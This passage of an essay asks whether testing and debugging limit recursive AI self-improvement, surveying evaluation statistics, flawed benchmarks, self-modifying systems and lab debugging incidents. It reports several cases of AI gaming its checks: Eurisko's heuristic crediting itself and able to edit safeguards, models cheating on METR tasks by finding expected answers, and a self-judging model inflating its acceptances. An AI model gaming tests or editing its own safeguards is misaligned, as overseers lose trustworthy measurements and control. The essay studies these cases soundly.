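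An AI that trains a successor could therefore prove that its training code does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the resulting network will be better. It could replace a vague goal like "better memory" with a precise one, such as answering at least 900 of 1,000 chosen questions about past jobs. The obvious way to check this is to ask the successor those questions, but its score would not prove anything about how it would answer others.

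## Testing whether a modification is an improvement

A successor that answers 900 of 1,000 questions about past jobs might fail the next question, but its score is still good evidence that it has a useful memory. AI developers rely on this kind of evidence. They test the old and new versions on a set of tasks and keep the new one if it succeeds more often. But a version can also do better by luck, and the smaller the gain, the more trials it takes to rule that out.

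### How many trials a small gain takes

Suppose an AI completes half of its jobs and changes its memory in the hope of completing more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample of all the questions someone might have asked, much as a pollster treats voters. If a version succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* tasks, its score typically misses *p* by about

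√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which statisticians call the standard error. With 1,000 tasks and a success rate of 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two versions has a larger standard error, because luck affects both scores:

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*).

Here that is about 2.2 points, so 1,000 tasks reveal very little about a one-point gain.

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. To meet the first condition, they ignore any measured difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To meet the second, the real difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, so that bad luck hides it only one time in five. The real difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the number of trials for each version:

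*n* = 2.8² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes 2.8² × 0.4999 / 0.01², or about 39,000 trials per version, while detecting a rise to 55% takes 2.8² × 0.4975 / 0.05², or about 1,600.

Published comparisons often use far fewer questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for such calculations, warns that a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often just noise. In one public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant. Error bars can also be too narrow if they are calculated as though related questions were independent, because related questions provide less information. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true standard error was about three times the simple estimate, so the test was only as informative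 as about 1,000 unrelated questions.

Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by giving both versions the same tasks, so that neither gets easier tasks by chance. A correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results halves the number of trials needed.

For tasks that are either passed or failed, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose only the new version passes 8% of the tasks, and only the old one passes 7%. Detecting this one-point gain with McNemar's test takes about 12,000 tasks instead of 39,000.

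The disagreement between two versions rarely gets close to zero, because AIs are inconsistent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a research organisation that measures what AIs can do, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two runs of the same version would therefore disagree on perhaps 10 to 15% of these tasks.

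Running each task several times and averaging the results removes much of this inconsistency, but it doesn't correct for a small or unusual sample of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty varies evenly from easy to impossible, unlimited repetition reduces the variance of a model's score by only two-thirds.

### Long jobs and rare failures

If each job takes five hours, running 39,000 trials for each of two versions would take 390,000 hours, or about 44 years for a single copy of the AI.

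Rare failures also take many trials to detect. Suppose the AI's new memory method loses one note in a thousand. A test that stores and retrieves 1,000 notes has a 37% chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 3,000 notes to bring that chance down to 5%. Retrieving 3,000 notes might take a few seconds. But if the fault appeared in only one month-long job in a thousand, an equally good test would take 3,000 months of work.

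A test for rare failures must itself have very few faults. METR (2026) explains that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. To find the length of task that an AI completes 99% of the time, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect AI could score no higher than 98%.

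### When the tests are wrong

More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot correct a bad test. Many of the tests in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for whether AIs can repair real software, turned out to be bad. The benchmark, released in 2023, uses faults that people had already repaired in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check whether the AI's version fixes the fault without breaking anything else.

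OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three checking each, and OpenAI kept 500.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required features that the problem description didn't mention, and others accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that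 uses another name fails.

About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a flawless programmer who never guessed a missing requirement might score around 84%. An AI could do better only by guessing well or by having seen the answers, and all the leading models OpenAI tested had seen some of them. When given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original repair exactly. OpenAI was partly judging its own models, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

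OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are easy to pass because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete repair.

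An AI that kept whichever version scored highest on these benchmarks would select partly for skill at guessing function names. Running more rounds would not average this error out, because each round would favor the same irrelevant skill.

### When passing is not enough

Correct tests can still leave out things that matter. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 AI-written repairs for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all these repairs had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted. They didn't know which repairs came from AIs.

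The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR adjusted the AIs' results for how strict and inconsistent these reviewers were. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to use. Many had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the original problem.

METR does not conclude that AIs can't write acceptable repairs, because each AI had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may well do better. The repairs that broke other code are more worrying than the ones with poor style, because they caused regressions that the tests missed.

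Replacing the tests with expert judgment would again make the verdict depend partly on luck, since these experts rejected almost a third of the repairs that their own projects had accepted.

A system can also score well without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the test's files. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

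### Outgrown tests

A set of tasks that is hard enough to test one version of an AI may be too easy for the next. Once two versions pass nearly all the tasks, only the few remaining ones can show which version is better.

METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It also changed or removed dozens of tasks, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI could easily cheat. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly outgrown. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that its measurements above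 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate. In March, METR (2026) calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced this to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

METR also recalculated the time horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model is strictly better than the real one, yet its time horizon came out at nine hours instead of 12. This happened because METR fits a single S-shaped curve to success rates at all task lengths. Removing the failures on easy tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. An AI that relied on time horizon to judge its modifications could therefore reject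 a real improvement.

METR could write longer tasks, but it describes building tasks and timing people on them as very expensive. A company that only wants to compare two versions of an AI can skip the human timings, but it still needs tasks hard enough to show a difference between the versions, and a way to score the results. If AIs progress to jobs that take people months, each trial will probably take longer, although AIs are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete.

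### When a small experiment misleads

Developers try most ideas on small networks first, and a gain they find there can disappear in a large one. The idea may fix a weakness that only small networks have, or it may depend on a quirk of the data. The apparent gain may also have been chance. If developers test 100 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level, two or three will look like improvements by luck, and developers will then try those in the expensive run.

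Optimizers are a well-documented example of a gain that shrinks as networks grow. An optimizer is the rule that sets how much training changes each weight. AdamW was the standard choice for years, and supporters of newer optimizers have claimed that theirs train a network 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers on networks of four sizes after tuning each one carefully. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on networks with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on networks with 1.2 billion.

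Other results for Muon look more favorable, but they mostly concern larger batches rather than larger networks. A batch is the text the network processes between adjustments. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% less text than AdamW, and that this advantage holds or grows as batches get larger. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon stayed stable with large batches while AdamW had problems. But a saving of 10 to 15% is a speedup of about 1.1 to 1.2 times, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found for their largest networks.

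The gain can even become a loss. Developers usually train a network on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further for a particular use. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough text in the first stage, networks trained with the optimizer AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon, another optimizer. In larger networks, AdamW overtook Muon with less text per weight. A developer who tested only small networks, or stopped testing before fine-tuning, could choose the wrong optimizer.

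In another case, Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Their most effective method worked in small experiments but brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic's researchers explained that the agents tend to exploit opportunities peculiar to the models and data they are given. The result does not rule out a small gain, which a limited number of trials could easily miss.

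In a later, more successful project, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct unsafe behavior in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That solution consisted of just over 2,000 training examples, so it was small enough to try on a very large model. Testing a new architecture at full size, by contrast, requires training a whole network from scratch.

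### Why testing may be cheaper than it looks

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. No computer today can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but any computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. Similarly, someone might need a year to invent a faster way to train small networks, but only a day to time it. If most improvements are like this, an AI could confirm its ideas quickly even if it took a long time to come up with them.

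This works when there is one answer to examine and a clear standard for judging it. A claim that a memory method never loses a note is harder to check, because it covers every note the AI might ever store. Checking may also become the larger part of the work as ideas become easier to produce. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the researchers behind the first Anthropic project as saying that the main bottleneck in their field is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

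Running tests in parallel saves more time. With 78,000 copies, the AI could finish the 44 years of five-hour jobs in five hours for the same computing bill, but a month-long job would still take a month. The surrounding work can also take longer than the runs. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs. A capable AI could probably take over much of this work.

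Detecting a large gain takes far fewer trials. A rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 per version, and the self-improving coding agent's rise from 17% to 53% would take only about two dozen. An AI improving fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion would presumably make some gains of this size. It could also test small changes in bundles. If twenty changes together bring a gain of 20 points, 90 trials per version are enough to detect it, although the AI will not learn which of the twenty did harm. A large average gain can also hide a rare fault. If the new version loses one note in a thousand, and each of its 90 trials uses one note, the chance of seeing the fault is less than 10%.

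An AI doesn't need the usual level of certainty either, provided enough of the changes it tries are improvements. Suppose it gives each version 1,600 trials and adopts any change that scores higher. It will then adopt about 71% of changes that improve it by one point and about 29% of changes that make it one point worse. If gains and losses are equally common, it improves with far less testing than the formula requires. But if only one change in ten is a gain and the rest are losses, it adopts between three and four harmful changes for each helpful one, and gets worse.

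AIs can also help write and repair the tests. OpenAI says faulty benchmarks have become easier to detect because models can now inspect the instructions, tests and past attempts in detail. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

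Tests that check too little are a particular danger for an AI that tests itself, because it may overlook the same things in the tests that it overlooked in the code. An AI that forgot about the planner when it sorted its notes might not think to test the planner either.

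## What self-modifying programs have achieved

A compiler can already improve itself, though only once. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces code twice as fast as the old compiler's. The old compiler must first translate the new one into a working program, version 1, which produces fast code but runs slowly. Version 1 then compiles the same source code into version 2, which runs twice as fast. If version 2 compiles the source code again, the result is identical to version 2, because versions 1 and 2 do the same thing at different speeds. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, test for bugs by having it build itself repeatedly. If the second and third versions differ, something is wrong.

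The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the self-compiling compiler as an example in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the worry that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. The example shows that repeatedly running a program on itself need not improve it more than once. But a compiler has to preserve the behavior specified by the source code it compiles, so compiling itself never adds an optimization that nobody wrote. An AI can write source code that does something new, so its next round of self-improvement starts from a different program.

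### Eurisko and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Around 1980 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries. It could rewrite its heuristics, including the ones for rewriting heuristics. Its fleet designs won a national tournament of a space war game in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit because he had guided the search and thrown out bad results.

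One new heuristic in Lenat's program Eurisko quickly received almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he made a small part of the program that they could not edit. He later decided that such programs needed far more common-sense knowledge, and turned to Cyc, a project to encode that knowledge.

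The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, started as a short program that used a language model to write several improved versions of a piece of code and kept the one that scored best. The researchers then gave it its own code to improve. Later versions of the optimizer did better than the first with GPT-4, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The experiment ran for only a few rounds, but it suggests that the same process can make a program better or worse, depending on the model it uses.

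### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. They started with a simple coding agent, a scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite only whole files.

The program keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the best agents go on to a set of 200. Agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code do not enter the archive.

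After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task and choose the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. People had already built similar features into other coding agents, so the program was partly catching up. On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organizers had checked.

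Only 51.3% of the modified agents could still edit code. About 39 of the 80 changes therefore produced an agent that could not, a high failure rate for such a small program. Tests with an altered version of the program showed that the archive limited the harm from these failures.

| How the program worked | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Agents that could still edit code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
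| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always modified the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| The original agent made every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always modified the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The bottom row comes closest to what Andrew worried about in 2008. An AI that always builds on its latest version keeps every bad change that doesn't cripple it, and the one in that row gained nothing on Polyglot in 80 rounds. Going back to the best earlier agent recovered most of the difference. Allowing weaker agents to have descendants also helped, because the best agent on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

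The third row is the most relevant to recursion. Gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes. When improved agents made them, the final score was 11 points higher, and 41 out of 80 changes left a working agent instead of 26. So the program apparently became better at modifying itself without breaking. This is encouraging for people who expect an intelligence explosion, but it comes from one run of each kind on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers repeated the full program only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

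Some of the gains look partly like luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, even though the original agent did equally well on both. Some gains were also specific to one model. The Polyglot agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 1.3 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.2, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of 225 tasks. The gains of the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified carried over much better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold.

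A run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and ended when it reached the planned 80 rounds. The program worked on two agents at a time, so each round took about eight hours, including the tests. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the program would have kept improving in a longer run.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They took the measures that earlier programs had used to choose which agent to modify and correlated them with how well each agent's descendants eventually did. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

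Their own program judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate is

(tasks passed by the clade) / (tasks attempted by the clade).

If agent A passes 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 30 of 80, its clade (the agent and its descendants together) scores 40%. If agent B passes only 8 of 20 but its descendants pass 48 of 80, its clade scores 56%, and the program will usually modify B next. Clade scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' success on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

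Part of this advantage may be statistical. Luck strongly affects a score based on a few tasks, which weakens the score's correlation with anything else, whereas a clade's score combines many more tests. An agent's true ability may therefore predict its descendants' performance better than its measured score does, but an AI deciding which change to keep has only the measured score.

The new program also spends less time testing hopeless agents. Earlier programs put every new agent through a fixed set of tasks, even if it failed nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine hands out one task at a time, mostly to agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when

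*N*^α ≥ the number of agents it already has,

where *N* is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, it needs 900 tests before it creates its 31st agent.

Using GPT-5 mini, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.67% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, with 2.38 times less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The better of the two systems it was compared with solved 53.33%, a difference of only two tasks. More impressively, when its agent was switched to the larger GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same benchmark.

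The finding about descendants suggests that checking changes may be slow. An AI can learn within hours whether a change made it better at programming, but to learn whether the change made it better at improving itself, it has to make further changes and see how they turn out. At eight hours per round, following one line of descendants for five generations takes 40 hours, and the result from a single line may be misleading by chance.

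### Successors from 2026

People wrote the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that maintains the archive and chooses which agent to modify, and the agents cannot change it. Two other programs, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let the AI edit the procedure for modification too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says Gödel Agent works through monkey patching, which means replacing functions while the program is running. Andrew thought that replacing functions this way would break any nontrivial program.

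Control over the procedure does not guarantee good changes. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) ran HyperAgents for 40 generations, and each new agent had to solve at least four of ten preliminary programming tasks to qualify for a full evaluation. In the median run, only two of the 40 generations (5%) qualified. When the researchers added a model that predicts how a proposed change will affect performance and learns from the results, the share rose to 45%, and the average success rate on the preliminary tasks rose from 17% to 29.5%.

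One way an intelligent AI could reduce testing is by correctly predicting which changes will fail and skipping them. However, a much simpler method did about as well on the preliminary tasks. When HyperAgents revised every draft once, without a prediction model, the average success rate rose to 29.25%. Using both methods raised it to 36.5%. Many of the failures must therefore have been mistakes that the AI could have caught by checking its draft again.

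### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025), announced in the same month as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves programs other than itself. It keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

Google used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its AI models. AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of numerical code, 23% faster, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also made FlashAttention, which performs a central calculation in many language models, up to 32.5% faster. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's better way of scheduling jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

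Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of the main component of its successors. But this feedback loop is weak. Running 23% faster cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. If AlphaEvolve saved another 1% with every new Gemini model, it would take about 70 models to halve the training time.

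Kernel optimization is ideal for automatic checking, because a program can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. People still did some of the checking on AlphaEvolve's other work. VentureBeat reports that Google's chip designers verified a circuit it had altered before the circuit went into an upcoming chip.

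Getting the evaluator right can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve for research spent many months working out which hidden constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Their experience supports the objection's third premise, at least for problems where nobody knows at the start how to recognize a good answer.

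### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an AI agent look for faster ways to train a small language model. The agent could edit only the training code. After each change, it trained the model for five minutes and kept the change if the result improved.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent therefore found an improvement about once every 35 experiments, or every 2.4 hours, and each one cut the larger model's training time by about 0.6% on average.

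Judging each change by one five-minute run will let through some that scored well by chance, but the test on a larger model makes it unlikely that the whole gain was luck. The agent was partly debugging Karpathy's code. He had already tuned it carefully by hand, and some of the improvements corrected things he had overlooked, such as a missing multiplier in one of the network's calculations.

The experiment has little to do with recursion, because the same agent proposed the changes throughout. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also objects that research of this kind is too narrow. Still, the experiment is a small-scale version of training a successor. Generation time was five minutes because the network was tiny.

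### Faults, gains and the improver

The table compares these programs on three points that matter for the debugging objection.

| Program | Faults | Gains over time | Did it improve the part that makes improvements? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-compiling compiler | None, if the compiler is correct | One gain, then none | Only its speed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Half the changes were crippling, but the archive excluded them | Rose over 80 rounds, with dips | The scaffold, but not the model or the search |
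| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Gave fewer tests to weak agents | Rose within a fixed budget | The scaffold, but not the model or the search |
| AlphaEvolve | The evaluator screened them out | Separate savings on separate problems | Slightly, by speeding up Gemini's training |
| autoresearch | Undone after each failed experiment | 20 small gains in two days | No |

Faults were common in the Gödel machines, but they did not accumulate in the archives as long as the tests could detect them. The 2025 self-improving coding agent did well in its own experiment, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison it ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. Reliably discarding bad versions therefore seems to matter more than making few mistakes.

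Faults that the tests miss can still carry over from one version to the next. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics experiment in which the program's changes repeatedly passed their tests, although the robot never succeeded at the task. In another experiment, a model that judged its own answers accepted more and more of them while its accuracy stayed the same.

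Complexity may also have grown along with performance. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found that higher-scoring programs written by self-improving agents tended to be larger and more complex. The correlation between score and length was 0.54 on one benchmark but only 0.13 on a circle-packing problem. These programs averaged from a few hundred to about 2,000 lines, which is too small for the problems OS/360 had to appear.

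Whether gains shrink is harder to judge. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so gains measured this way must eventually shrink even if the AI keeps getting better. A single run can also make a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process.

The evidence is thinnest on whether these programs became better at improving themselves. An unchanged improver can also produce a long series of gains, so a better final agent does not show that the improver got better. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which researchers give the early and late improvers the same starting program and budget and compare the results. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran this test. A successful swap test shows only one gain in the ability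 to improve. To show that such gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find the gains growing.

In nearly all these experiments, the underlying model's weights also stayed fixed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's published results, therefore treats them as evidence that bounded improvement is possible, not that it can continue without limit. If such a program stopped improving, the cause could be the frozen model rather than debugging. Continued improvement would show that an AI can manage changes to a small scaffold, which is the easiest part of itself to read, test and restore.

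Zhang and colleagues expect that agents like theirs could one day rewrite their own training code and produce new models. They left this for later work because training a model takes a lot of computing power.

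## Debugging and checking in today's AI laboratories

AI companies regularly train new models, a step that was too expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and their own AIs now help. These companies are therefore a good place to test the objection's fourth premise, that finding faults and checking changes take up enough of each round to determine how fast the AI improves. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 cover code, experiments and completed tasks rather than hours of debugging, so the evidence on this premise is indirect. METR researchers have said that the laboratories could release many more useful facts about how AI affects their research.

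### A rare crash in GPT-4.5

Members of the team that built OpenAI's GPT-4.5 discussed its training in a recorded conversation in 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on the recording, quotes them as saying that a training run is very unlikely to start without bugs. They usually start a run with many unresolved problems, because solving them all first would delay it too long.

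One fault crashed the GPT-4.5 training run only about once every hundred or thousand steps (adjustments of the weights), so it would have been easy to ignore. The team also had several other open bugs with seemingly different symptoms. When the engineers voted on the likeliest cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free code library that many AI developers use. According to Timewell, the team had first suspected its own, more complicated code. The PyTorch function accessed the wrong part of memory only with certain data.

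Somebody found the fault by reading the code, including an unlikely path that OpenAI's program took and most other people's programs probably didn't. Fixing it also made the other open bugs disappear.

So there were far fewer faults than the team's list of bugs suggested. Brooks described the opposite, where one repair leads to several more. The search should also suit an AI, which can read every unlikely path without getting bored and doesn't need to vote on where to look first. But somebody still has to decide that a crash in one step out of a thousand is worth investigating.

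Faults that never crash the run are harder to notice. The main sign of trouble is the network's average error. It combines the results of millions of operations, so a small fault in one of them barely changes it. The arithmetic also varies slightly from run to run, so an odd reading may be harmless, and repeating the run to find out is expensive. OpenAI's engineers compared watching these signals to reading tea leaves. One guessed that runs that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

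### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults can also appear after training, in the software that runs the model for its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Repaired or undone | Why it was hard to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September | At first it affected only 0.8% of requests to one model |
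| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | 2 September | It only occasionally produced odd output, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| A compiler produced faulty code for choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | It came and went, depending partly on whether debugging tools were running |

The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when engineers changed how they spread work among the servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Because the change seemed routine, the engineers did not immediately connect it with the sudden rise in complaints.

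The compiler fault began with a bug fix. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently. They corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

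But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the likeliest words, and for some models and workloads the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results. The engineers had repaired the first fault correctly, but their repair still caused a regression. The second fault was difficult to trace because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

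Users exposed all three problems. They began complaining in early August, but for most of the month Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. Its tests missed the faults partly because the scores were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A more capable AI might recover even better, which would make faults in the systems that run it harder to detect. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

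Undoing the changes was comparatively easy once Anthropic knew which ones to undo. Most of the delay came earlier, while complaints accumulated and engineers tried to work out what the complaints had in common. A faster programmer would not have made the complaints arrive sooner. But Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and it runs tests continuously on the systems its customers use, so similar faults should take less time to notice.

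### Reviewing code with AI

In spring 2026 Anthropic had to trace another set of complaints, about its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three separate changes. One was meant to save money by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It should have done this once, but it did it on every later turn too, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices.

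The faulty change had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shipped it on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April. Finding the cause took over a week, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms.

Afterwards, Anthropic asked two models to review the change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that better models can catch faults that earlier reviews missed, though one bug is a very small sample. Anthropic chose a change that it already knew was faulty, so the test does not show how often the model would wrongly flag a good one.

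In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website if it had reviewed every change. This is Anthropic's estimate of its own model, and it implies that Claude would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

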